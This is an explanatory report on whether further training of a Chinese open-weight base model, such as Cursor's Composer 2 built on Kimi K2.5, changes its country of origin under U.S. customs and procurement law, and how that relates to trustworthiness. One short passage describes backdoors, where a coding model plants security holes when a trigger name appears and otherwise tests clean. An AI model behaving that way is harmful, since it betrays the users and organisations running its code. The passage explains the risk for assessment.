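# When Fine-Tuning a Foreign Base Model Changes Its Origin and Trustworthiness

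## Foreign base models and what is done to them

Many American companies that sell AI products start with a base model, which another developer has already trained, and train it further to suit the product. Since 2025, many of these base models have come from China, where developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish capable models for anyone to download. The resulting product may have an American name and run on American servers, even though a Chinese company trained the original model.

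Further training raises a legal question, whether the model gains a new country of origin, and a practical one, whether the training removes hidden or unwanted behavior that the base model had. The two are easy to confuse. There are roughly three views. Some people hold that the last major transformation determines origin, so enough American training makes a model American. Others hold that a model keeps the origin of its base weights, however they are later changed. Others think origin matters less than who controls the model and how it behaves in tests.

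### Weights and pre-training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program turns text into numbers, combines those numbers with the weights, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Two models that run the same program can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

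The weights start random. In pre-training, the long and expensive initial run, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and has it predict each next token. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Most of a model's general knowledge and skill comes from this stage.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its trained weights, so that anyone can download and run them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also includes the ability to modify them in its definition. The release usually leaves out the training data, so a company that downloads the model has all of its weights but only a partial account of how they were produced. The company also can't tell just by inspecting the weights what the model will do in every situation.

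### What developers do to a base model

Post-training is any training after the initial run, and fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model's weights on new data. Methods differ in how many weights they change and by how much, and one can be large while the other is small.

The lightest common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Much of a model consists of large grids of weights. For a grid W, the developer trains two thin grids, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Adding BA can change every entry of W, but only in a few coordinated patterns. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

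Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers to example prompts. A developer can train an adapter or the full set of weights. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, but usually only slightly, because the examples amount to a tiny fraction of the text used in pre-training.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. This works well where checking an answer is easier than writing one, as with computer code. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained from a Chinese base. The team let reinforcement learning update all of the roughly one trillion weights, which would fill about a terabyte at one byte per weight. The changes from one training step compressed to a few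 gigabytes, though changes add up over the many steps of a run.

Continued pre-training resumes the original training procedure, predicting the next token, on a large new body of text, usually from one field. It updates all the weights and can change them much more than supervised fine-tuning does, because it uses far more data.

Two other operations use no new training data. In merging, a developer combines the weights of two or more related models, for instance by averaging each weight across the models, which changes every weight on which they differ. In quantization, a developer stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. This rounds nearly every weight, but the aim is to keep the model's behavior the same.

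The share of weights altered doesn't reliably show how much a model has changed. Quantization alters almost all of the weights without training the model on anything new. A LoRA adapter can turn a general chatbot into a specialist while leaving every original weight unchanged.

All of these operations produce a derivative model, which is a model made by changing another model's weights. A model's lineage is the chain of models from which its weights descend. A merged model has more than one parent. Distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, need not create this kind of descent, because a developer can do it without having the other model's weights.

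### Origin and trustworthiness

Country of origin is a legal status that a government assigns to a product to set duties, decide whether its agencies may buy the product, or require a label. When a product has passed through several countries, under American law its origin commonly depends on whether processing in the last one was a substantial transformation, meaning that it gave the product a new name, character or use. An official or a court can settle the question with a ruling.

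In this report, a model's trustworthiness is what one can justifiably expect it to do. That expectation rests on evidence, such as test results and knowledge of how the developer trained the model and who had the chance to tamper with it. Trustworthiness comes in degrees and depends on the task. One might reasonably trust a model to summarize refund requests but not to write software for a bank.

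A ruling on origin does not change a model's weights. If a customs official decided that a retrained Chinese model was American, its outputs would stay the same. A lightly adapted Chinese model might remain legally Chinese forever, even if all it ever did was answer questions about check-in times. Origin has some bearing on trust because it indicates who had the opportunity to plant something in the model and what pressures they were under. It is one piece of evidence among several, and a new legal label does not erase it.

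The hidden behavior that worries people most is the backdoor, which someone plants in a model and which stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a prompt contains a certain company's name, and then leave a security hole. A tester who does not know the name could run thousands of prompts and see nothing wrong. Political censorship is easier to detect, because anyone who asks a model about a forbidden subject can see the refusal or the slanted answer. Either behavior might pass from a base model to its derivatives, and further training may affect the two differently.

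### The case of Composer 2

Cursor is a coding tool, made by the San Francisco company Anysphere, that uses an AI model to read and edit a programmer's files. Anysphere trains some of Cursor's models itself, under the name Composer. When the first Composer came out in October 2025, programmer and blogger Simon Willison noticed that Anysphere did not say in the announcement whether it had trained the model from scratch or started from an open-weight one. Someone asked Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cursor, who replied that the team's main focus was reinforcement learning.

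The March 2026 announcement of Composer 2 also left out the base model, but this time outsiders identified it within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer who goes by Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and found a model identifier in an outgoing request. It contained the string "kimi-k2p5", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery, but congressional investigators later attributed it to an independent developer, which is consistent with VentureBeat's account. Fynn's method worked only because Anysphere had left a recognizable name in the traffic. Otherwise, an outsider would have needed fingerprinting, which looks for measurable patterns in a model's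 weights or outputs that indicate its lineage.

Anysphere confirmed the finding. Aman Sanger, one of its founders, wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog." In a public message that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and explained that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorized commercial partnership. Anysphere therefore had permission to use the model but failed to tell its customers.

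Later that month the company published the details, and Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The Cursor Research Team had picked it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, similar measures, and how efficiently they would run. The team then put it through continued pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code, followed by a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks and then reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The team rewarded correct code, good coding style, and clear communication, and penalized habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also added some new layers, trained from scratch, to make the model produce text faster. During reinforcement learning, the computers that generated the model's attempts were in both the United States and Europe, which could matter when deciding in which country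 the transformation took place.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final Composer 2 model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that figure, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had. The Decoder reported the same remark as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would be a different quantity. A figure for the successor model, Composer 2.5, makes eWeek's reading more likely. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) put Cursor's share of the total compute for that model, which starts from the same Kimi weights, at 85%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the data used in the extra training is undisclosed.

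These percentages measure computing effort. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate attempts and only part of it to change weights, so a 75% share of compute does not mean that 75% of the model is new. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it and 73.0 according to Moonshot. The Cursor Research Team described the two models as similar on that test. The training made the model far better at the particular work Cursor wanted it to do. Both tests measure coding skill, so they provide no evidence for or against hidden behavior.

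The episode led the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, to write to Anysphere and Airbnb in April 2026 about their use of Chinese models. They published their findings on November 20 (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Anysphere had told them that it "plans to explore phasing out PRC-developed open-weight models because of geopolitical risk". Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, pointed out that this was only a plan to explore, with no decision or timetable. By then Anysphere belonged to SpaceX, which had models of its own. SpaceX completed the purchase in August, and Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6, released that same week, as an early look at what the two companies could build together.

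### How common the practice is

The chairmen regard such use as a security risk and want Chinese models kept out of federal systems. Their investigation also provides facts about that use. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap" before the inquiry opened, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

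DoorDash, a food delivery company that the committees added to the inquiry in July, told them it had used 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. It could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Companies can download weights for free and run them on their own machines, so adoption is hard to measure from sales figures, and researchers count downloads instead. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported an earlier count of popular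 new models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which gave China 44% and the United States 28%. Downloads are a rough measure at best, because an automated system may fetch the same file a thousand times and a large company may serve millions of customers from a single download.

Chinese models processed roughly 60% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send work to competing models, according to Bloomberg data in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). A separate estimate put the share at 63% in early July 2026, up from less than 10% a year before. However, OpenRouter probably attracts customers who compare prices, and its data do not include what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

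The most relevant numbers on retrained models are counts of derivatives. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that Qwen was the base of 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, found that the site held more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives by March 2026. These counts cover only models that people chose to share on Hugging Face, so they leave out proprietary commercial models such as Anysphere's Composer 2.

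## The view that origin follows the last substantial transformation

On this view, a product legally originates where it was last substantially transformed, wherever its components came from. American officials already apply this rule to toothbrushes, flashlights and office software, and a company that retrains a Chinese model in California could try to rely on it.

Congress has written detailed origin rules for textiles and clothing but not for imports in general, so judges have decided the origin of other goods case by case for more than a century. The trade lawyer John Peterson, in *Substantial Transformation*, calls the resulting rule the worst available except for all the others. The decisions are not always consistent, and the main ones concern physical goods.

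### Corks and brushes

The wording of the test comes from a dispute over duty on corks for beer bottles. Anheuser-Busch imported the corks from Spain, paid duty on them, and used them in bottles of beer that it then exported. An 1890 law let companies reclaim most of the duty on imported materials used to manufacture goods in the United States for export. The brewer claimed $27,000, arguing that it had manufactured new articles out of the corks. Its workers had sorted, branded, washed, and steamed them, sealed their pores in a bath of glycerin and alcohol, and dried them, a process that took one to three days.

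In *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Association v. United States* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim. "Manufacture implies a change," the Court wrote, "but every change is not manufacture." Manufacture required a new and different article with "a distinctive name, character, or use", and a treated cork was still a cork. This was so even though the treatment was skilled and, as the lower court had accepted, necessary to export beer safely.

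In *Gibson-Thomsen* (1940), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals applied the same test to origin labels. The law required foreign goods to be marked with their country of origin so that the final buyer could see it. An importer brought in wooden blocks marked "Japan", which were drilled and fitted with bristles in the United States to make hairbrushes and toothbrushes. The drilling destroyed the marks. The court held that the brushes did not need the Japanese mark, because the blocks had become part of a new article with a new name, character and use.

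Peterson points out that drilling holes and inserting bristles is not sophisticated work. The brewer did more to its corks, but its claim failed. The outcome in both cases depended on whether the work produced a different article.

### Which of the three counts most

In principle, a change in name, character or use is enough by itself for a substantial transformation, but courts give name the least weight, partly because a seller could otherwise change a product's origin by relabeling it. In one 2022 decision, both sides agreed that the finished goods had new names, but the judge still ordered a trial on character and use. Peterson knew of no recent decision that found a substantial transformation based on a change of name alone.

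Character means the essential structure, form, materials or function of a thing. It is probably the least objective of the three, and courts often consider it together with use. A change in use is strong evidence and fairly easy to prove, because people in the trade can testify about what they buy the product for. Some courts also consider how much value the work added, or whether it turned a product that only manufacturers buy into one that consumers buy.

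Courts often treat processing a single material differently from assembling many parts. With a single material, they first ask whether the process made a new article or only improved the old one. Judges have found no transformation in drawing steel rod into wire or in turning frozen orange juice concentrate back into juice, but they have found one in galvanizing steel and in cutting and sewing cloth into pillowcases. Further training is arguably closer to processing a single material, but these decisions do not clearly show whether it would count as a transformation.

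### Programming a chip

Two decisions from 1982 offer the closest analogies to AI models. In *Texas Instruments Inc. v. United States*, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals considered camera parts from Taiwan. The parts could enter the United States duty-free under a program for developing countries if at least 35% of their value came from Taiwan. Most of the materials were American, but workers in Taiwan had cut silicon slices into chips, mounted the chips on metal frames, connected them with gold wire and sealed them in plastic.

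The lower court had held that assembling components could never produce a material that counted toward the 35%. The appeals court reversed, finding that the work in Taiwan was more than mere assembly and had produced new articles. It also called substantial transformation a "mixed question of technology and customs law", so a judge must understand what a process physically does before deciding its legal effect.

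*Data General Corp. v. United States*, decided later that year, concerned programming. Data General bought PROMs, memory chips that a user could program once. An American manufacturer had made the silicon wafers, but packaging them abroad had made the chips legally foreign. Data General programmed the chips in the United States and sent them abroad again for assembly onto circuit boards. The company would owe less duty on the imported boards if the programmed chips counted as American.

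The Court of International Trade, the federal court that hears customs disputes, rejected the government's argument that programming a chip was a finishing touch. The government had pointed out that making a chip took 11 or 13 steps and about 320 hours, while programming it took one quick step. The court reasoned that although copying a pattern onto a chip was quick, designing the pattern took an engineer with years of experience. Programming also opened or closed tiny connections inside the chip, which was a physical change even though nobody could see it. Before programming, the chip could not store or retrieve any information, so programming gave it its whole function.

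The judge compared this to wiring a circuit board by hand, which the regulations already listed as a substantial transformation. The judge wrote that courts should read customs law with "such elasticity as may be necessary to keep pace" with electronics. That passage is the best judicial support for extending the test to AI models. But the chip did nothing useful before Data General programmed it, and the change was permanent for practical purposes.

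### Flashlights and power supplies

*Energizer Battery* (2016) made the test harder to pass. The company assembled a military flashlight in the United States from about 50 components, nearly all of them Chinese, and wanted to sell it to the government. The Court of International Trade concluded that the components had not been substantially transformed. Each had kept its form, and each had a predetermined end use because its maker had designed it for this flashlight. The assembly was also fairly simple.

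Judges on the same court soon became uncomfortable with this reasoning. *Cyber Power Systems* concerned backup power supplies and a surge protector that a Taiwanese company made in the Philippines, mostly from Chinese parts. The company had moved production there after the United States imposed extra tariffs on Chinese goods. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that collects duties and rules on origin, said the products were still Chinese because Chinese circuit boards gave them their "essence".

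In 2022 the court refused to decide the case without a trial, but it rejected the government's main arguments. It reasoned that nearly every part has a predetermined use, so if that ruled out a transformation, assembly could never change a product's origin, and that a finished flashlight plainly differs from a pile of 50 parts. The *Energizer* court had accepted that "sufficiently complex" assembly could confer origin, but what counted as sufficient was "a bit of a mystery". The judge also noted that the tariffs were meant to encourage companies to move production out of China.

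The company won the argument about which test applied, but it failed to prove at trial that most of its products passed. KPMG (2023) reported that the court found only one of the five power supply models had become a product of the Philippines. The other four, and the surge protector, were Chinese. The court again refused to decide origin by looking for the product's essence.

CBP's essence approach would tend to assign a derivative model the origin of its base weights, which hold most of the model's general knowledge. Peterson illustrates the approach with a 2018 ruling on a printer assembled in the United States from about 1,100 parts made in four Asian countries. CBP ruled that the printer was Japanese because its main circuit board and firmware (software built into the device) came from Japan, even though no one had made the printer there.

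### How customs officials rule on software

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer can run. The software build includes this step, combining the parts, and fixing whatever breaks. CBP has consistently held that the build is a substantial transformation, so a program generally originates in the country where it is built, even if most of the programming happened elsewhere.

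As late as 2013, Murphy and Spuhler wrote in *CBP Issues Guidance on Country of Origin* that there was very little guidance on software. They were reporting on a 2012 CBP advisory ruling for Talend, an open-source software company that wrote source code in China and built the software in France or Germany. Talend estimated that programming took 15% of the work and the build 20%, according to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Software comes from the place where it’s converted into object code*. CBP ruled in Talend's favor, and Jakob described the ruling as covering open-source software transformed in an approved country, even if it was based on code from an unapproved one.

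The next year, in *Trade Agreements Act; Substantial Transformation; Country of Origin of Software* (2013), CBP considered DocAve, a set of business programs from the American company AvePoint. Teams in China worked 80% of the programming hours, and an American team did the whole build. CBP relied on the *Data General* decision. The modules could not run on their own, and the build turned them into a working product with a new name, character and use. CBP also mentioned that 68% of all development hours were American.

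In 2025 AvePoint asked about another program and submitted the same breakdown of hours. In *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025), CBP found the American build sufficient without relying on the 68%. It reasoned that the build changed the name from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program. This wording would fit almost any compiled program, so a company that controls where it builds its software can largely choose the software's origin.

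The build does not need to be laborious either. In an earlier ruling, *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2025), CBP considered Unifyia's identity-checking software. A team in India wrote 80% of the source code. American engineers cleaned and debugged it, and then a server in the United States automatically converted it to object code. CBP found that this conversion was the last substantial transformation.

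A compiler is supposed to preserve what the source code does, so a security hole hidden in a module from China would normally remain in the American object code unless someone caught it.

The ruling closest to adapting an open-weight model is *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2019), which has the same title as the Unifyia ruling issued six years later. It concerned a company that downloaded the open-source code for Android, Google's phone operating system. The company's programmers in Virginia and Canada removed and rewrote parts of the code and added their own, and the company then compiled everything in Virginia. CBP found a substantial transformation in the United States. It based this finding on the compiling and did not say how much of Android the company had to change, or whether the changes alone would have been enough.

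Unlike uncompiled source code, a downloaded model can already run, and after further training it is still a set of numbers used by much the same program. CBP's software rulings are therefore less helpful than they seem, and its rulings on devices that receive new software may be more relevant.

Those rulings have reached different results. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) found that American software had transformed a company's network switches, which could not work as network devices without it, according to FreightWaves' *CBP determines country of origin for Ethernet devices*. But CBP (2015) ruled that an HP laptop's origin was the same in all four production scenarios the company had proposed. Crowell & Moring's *Domestic Preferences* (2015) explained that the laptop's basic start-up software and operating system had been installed in another country. The laptop needed both to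 function as a computer, but CBP distinguished downloading software from programming and held that downloading was not enough to transform the laptop.

A 2017 decision may be worse for anyone hoping to give a model a new origin by specializing it. A company had installed software that turned ordinary computers, a Chinese ID scanner and other equipment into a visitor check-in system. Crowell & Moring's *Software Application Insufficient to Substantially Transform Existing Hardware Components* (2017) summarizes the decision as finding that the software gave the hardware a specific use but did not change its basic function.

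CBP appears never to have published a ruling on an AI model or its weights. The nearest ruling is *The country of origin of an AI hub* (2026), about a device that watches a room through cameras and adjusts the lights and temperature. A Korean company loaded its AI software onto a Chinese circuit board in Korea and assembled the device there from other Chinese parts. CBP ruled that the hub was Chinese because the board gave the product its character and the assembly was not complex enough. CBP did not discuss the AI software in its analysis, and its focus on one board looks a lot like the essence approach that the court had rejected three years earlier. Another ruling, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), also concerned hardware, an AI server rack.

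### Federal purchases

The test is most likely to affect a model when a company sells it to the federal government. For purchases above certain values, the Trade Agreements Act of 1979 generally limits agencies to products from the United States or designated countries, most of which have U.S. trade agreements. China is not a designated country. The Act uses the name, character and use test, and a company can ask CBP for a determination before making a sale.

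When the government buys a service, federal purchasing rules determine the service's origin by the country where the provider is established. An American company that runs the model on its own servers to answer an agency's requests may be selling a service. In that case, the agency might not need to apply the transformation test to the model, although it could still exclude the model on security grounds.

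*Acetris Health v. United States* (2020) made it easier for products to qualify as American. Acetris sold the Department of Veterans Affairs a hepatitis B drug, pressed into tablets in New Jersey from an active ingredient made in India. The department treated the tablets as Indian, relying on CBP's view that making the ingredient into tablets did not transform it. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that now handles customs and procurement cases, ruled for Acetris.

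The court gave two main reasons. First, the product was the tablet, and nobody had made it in India. Second, the purchasing rules define an American product as one either manufactured or substantially transformed in the United States, so a company that manufactures something there from foreign ingredients does not also need to show a substantial transformation. The court added that agencies must decide for themselves whether a product qualifies and are not bound by CBP's findings.

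Before *Acetris*, lawyers read *Energizer* as a warning. GW Thompson Law told contractors that producing something in an eligible country did not mean they had substantially transformed it there. That still applies to products from other designated countries, but American manufacturers now have a second way to qualify. In both of its 2025 software rulings, CBP said only that the last substantial transformation took place in the United States. It referred the question of whether the software was a "U.S.-made end product" to the purchasing agency, and pointed the companies to *Acetris*. No court seems to have decided whether further training counts as manufacturing a model.

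### Duties, labels and downloads

The test also determines which imports are subject to the extra tariffs on Chinese goods and which country's name must be marked on them. Courts have warned that the test may not work the same way under every statute, so a product's origin for one purpose may differ from its origin for another.

Neither set of rules is likely to cover a model downloaded from the internet. The US tariff schedule lists "telecommunications transmissions" among the things it does not treat as goods. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that the "articles" covered by a related part of trade law are material things, so the commission could not block digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas. The case did not concern tariffs or labels, but its reasoning would make it harder to argue that weights are an import. Most tariffs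 are also a percentage of a product's value, and an open-weight model usually costs nothing to download.

CBP found in 2025 that AvePoint's FLY Server was exempt from origin marking, but gave no reason in its published determination. A device that arrives with a model already installed is different because the device itself is plainly an import. OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* reported in July 2026 that American officials were looking closely at the spread of Chinese AI, and noted that restricting open-weight models would raise problems that earlier trade restrictions had not.

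Federal purchasing rules do not have this gap, because they cover whatever the agency buys, however it arrived. CBP's first two software decisions concerned programs delivered only by download, according to The Government Contractor (2014).

### "Made in USA" is a stricter standard

A company whose product passes the transformation test still may not be able to advertise it as "Made in USA". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, allows an unqualified claim only if "all or virtually all" of the product is American. Final assembly and all significant processing must take place in the United States, and almost all the materials must come from there. The brushes in *Gibson-Thomsen* would presumably fail this test because their wood came from Japan.

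In its 2013 ruling on DocAve, CBP found that the software was American for government purchases, but told the company to ask the FTC whether it could use the words "Made in the U.S.A." A model built from Chinese weights would have trouble meeting the FTC standard, however much training it received later, because those weights are a large foreign component. Its developer could still make a narrower claim, such as "further trained in the United States", if that were true.

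### The case for using the test for models

No court, agency or scholar appears to have argued in print that a model's origin should follow its last substantial transformation. Peterson comes closest, but he is writing about devices and their firmware. He argues that officials should not ignore software just because it isn't physical, and he asks whether origin should follow where the code was written or where it was loaded. He would leave the hardest questions to new regulations.

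Still, one can make a reasonable case for this view from the existing decisions. In *Data General*, changing the pattern of a foreign chip's connections gave it a new origin, even though no one could see the change and a machine could copy the pattern quickly. A model's behavior similarly depends on the pattern of its weights, which training can change a great deal. Designing that training takes the kind of expertise the judge thought the government had underestimated. The objection about predetermined use is also weaker for a general-purpose base model than for a flashlight part, because the model's developer did not design it for one particular product.

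Consistency also supports this view. If a program can be American when people in China or India did 80% of the programming, it seems odd to say that no amount of American training could make a model American. In the 2022 *Cyber Power* decision, the judge also thought it sensible policy for origin rules to reward companies that move valuable work out of China. Anyone who wants more AI development in the United States might apply the same reasoning to training.

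The test is also practical, because companies and agencies have used it for decades and CBP will apply it to a particular product on request. An alternative rule based on cost would require officials to set a threshold and audit training budgets. A rule that always followed the base weights would be simple except when a developer merged models from two countries.

The most serious legal difficulty is that the blank chip in *Data General* had no function before programming, while a base model can already write, translate and code when a company downloads it. If the company only improves one of those abilities, a judge might well compare the model to the corks and find that it was not substantially transformed.

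## Applying the test to a fine-tuned model

Customs officials rule on one product at a time, so this section applies the test to five specific cases, ranging from a Chinese model with a new label to an American model that learned a little from a Chinese one. No court or agency has ruled on anything like them, so each verdict is an argument about how the test should apply. A company could get an official answer by asking Customs and Border Protection for a final determination. In one such determination, the agency found that the Neat Board Pro, a video-conferencing screen, was last substantially transformed in Taiwan (Customs and Border Protection, 2025). Interested parties then had six weeks to challenge the finding in court.

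The first four cases assume that the base model counts as Chinese to begin with.

### A renamed copy

Suppose a company downloads a Chinese open-weight model, names it Liberty-1 and runs it on servers in Ohio. The company leaves the weights unchanged but adds a hidden instruction to every conversation so that the model gives its new name when users ask.

The company's best argument comes from the Unifyia ruling, in which an automatic conversion on an American server was enough. The owner of Liberty-1 could quantize the weights to fit its own chips, which is also an automatic conversion.

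But the downloaded model could already run, unlike source code before a build, and quantization would hardly change its behavior. The only other change is the new name, which matters little. The 2015 laptop ruling on downloaded software, reported by Crowell & Moring, also weighs against the company. Liberty-1 is still Chinese, and this is the easiest of the five cases.

### A small adapter for customer support

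Suppose a hotel chain trains a LoRA adapter on 100 million tokens of old support conversations. The model now answers in the chain's usual tone, can state the chain's cancellation rules, and passes angry guests to a human.

The hotel chain would argue that fine-tuning changed the model's use. The base model was for anyone who wanted text, while the fine-tuned model answers hotel guests, and people in the hotel business could testify that they would buy it only for that purpose. The small amount of training need not matter, because the court in *Data General* gave weight to the expertise behind a quick step. A good set of support conversations might reflect years of learning what guests ask and how to calm them down.

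The base model could probably do most of this job already if someone put the cancellation rules in its prompt. The adapter makes it cheaper and more consistent. That resembles the 2017 decision on the visitor check-in system, where a more specific use was not enough. The chain can also delete the adapter and get the base model back, whereas Data General's chips were, for practical purposes, permanently programmed. The chain could make the change look more permanent by adding the adapter's numbers to the original weights and saving the result as one file. But the model would behave the same way, and it would be strange if its origin depended on how the chain stored the numbers.

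The adapted model is probably still Chinese. Otherwise, any seller could change a model's origin in a day. In a 2025 trade case, *Slip Op. 25-60*, the court recognized a similar risk, noting that a producer may finish or assemble its goods in another country to avoid duties. Whether that works depends on whether the goods were substantially transformed there.

### Composer 2

Anysphere did far more to Kimi K2.5 than the hotel chain did to its model. It also changed the model's name, though Aman Sanger has since said the company will be clearer about provenance in future announcements, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

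The argument for a new origin rests mostly on how the model is used. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as a general model that developers could build into almost anything. Cursor trained Composer 2 for its own editor, and programmers get it as part of that editor. Besides the large gain on Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of multi-step command-line work. Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3 when Cursor ran it and 50.8 according to Moonshot.

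The training also taught the model to handle long tasks. When a task grew longer than the model could read at once, the model summarized its work so far and continued from the summary. The team also applied the reward for the finished task to these summaries, so the model got better at writing useful ones. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, this consistently led to fewer errors than using a separate prompt to shorten the history.

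For federal purchases, Anysphere could also cite *Acetris* to argue that Composer 2 was not made in China, just as the hepatitis tablets in that case were not made in India. This would help only if a court accepted that training a model counts as manufacturing it.

On the other hand, Kimi K2.5 could already write and fix code, and by Moonshot's figures it was about level with Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The team describes its method as specializing "a strong general-purpose model", and Moonshot wrote, in a message Willison reproduced, that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation". A judge who followed the beer corks case might find that fine-tuning greatly improved a coding model without making it a different product.

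This is a close call, and the answer may depend on who decides. Under its essence approach, CBP would probably base the model's origin on the Chinese base model, while the Court of International Trade might see a new product. The case against a transformation seems slightly stronger, because Kimi K2.5 was already good at programming.

Anysphere would also have to show where any transformation took place. The team generated some of the model's attempts in Europe and spread the main training job across GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. The split might not matter much for federal purchases, because most European countries are designated under the Trade Agreements Act.

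### What the base model could already do

The same difficulty comes up whenever a company fine-tunes a general model. The model's end use may already be predetermined, as it was for the flashlight parts in *Energizer*, but it is one of thousands of uses the model could have.

On a narrow reading of *Energizer*, a predetermined use counts only if the maker designed the part for that particular product. Moonshot did not design Kimi K2.5 for Cursor, so the objection would fail. On a broad reading, it would be enough that the final use was one of those the maker had in mind. Developers of general models hope people will use them for nearly everything, so hardly any fine-tuned model could get a new origin. The judge in *Cyber Power* objected to a similar result for assembled goods.

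Neither reading fits a general model very well. Cloth also has many possible uses, and judges have still found that cutting and sewing it into pillowcases transforms it. But cloth has to be sewn before it can be used as a pillowcase, while a general model can start answering hotel guests the day a company downloads it. So it seems more useful to test how well the base model does the final job before further training, given good instructions and the same tools. If it does the job almost as well as the fine-tuned model, the training has hardly changed the model's use, but if it mostly fails, the company has a much better claim that the training transformed it.

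CursorBench is fairly close to this comparison, because the Cursor team ran both models in its own software. Kimi K2.5 scored just over half as high as Composer 2, so it could do a good part of the job, but a programmer would notice the difference. The benchmark probably favors Composer 2 somewhat, since the team trained it for that software.

It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or just makes it use its old ones more reliably. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of bug in 1% of attempts. In 100 attempts, it has about a 63% chance of solving the bug at least once. Training that raises the success rate to 50% makes the model much more useful, even if the base model could have found the same solutions with enough attempts.

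Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes language models favor solutions they could already find. One way to check is to measure "best-of-K" performance, where the model tries each task K times and the task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training does only this, the model's average score should rise while its best-of-K score stays flat.

For Composer 2, both scores rose during reinforcement learning. The Cursor team concluded that the training had also increased the range of problems the model could solve. This is real evidence for a transformation, but it is limited. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in K attempts is

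1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 0.1% to 20%, its chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts rises from 1% to 89%. A best-of-K score can therefore increase greatly even when the model already had a small chance of success. To show that the base model lacked an ability, testers would need to see it fail over thousands of attempts. The team also measured these gains from the start of reinforcement learning, after continued pre-training, so they are not a direct comparison of Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5.

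A judge might not need to settle this, because an improvement in reliability can change what a product is good for. A brake that works one time in a hundred, for example, is no use for stopping a car. Raising a model's success rate from 1% to 50% could reasonably count as a change in use, whatever happened inside the model. Composer 2's improvement on CursorBench was smaller than that.

### More compute than the original run

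Suppose an American lab continues pre-training a Chinese base model until it has used more compute than the original developer did. A common estimate of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, is

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

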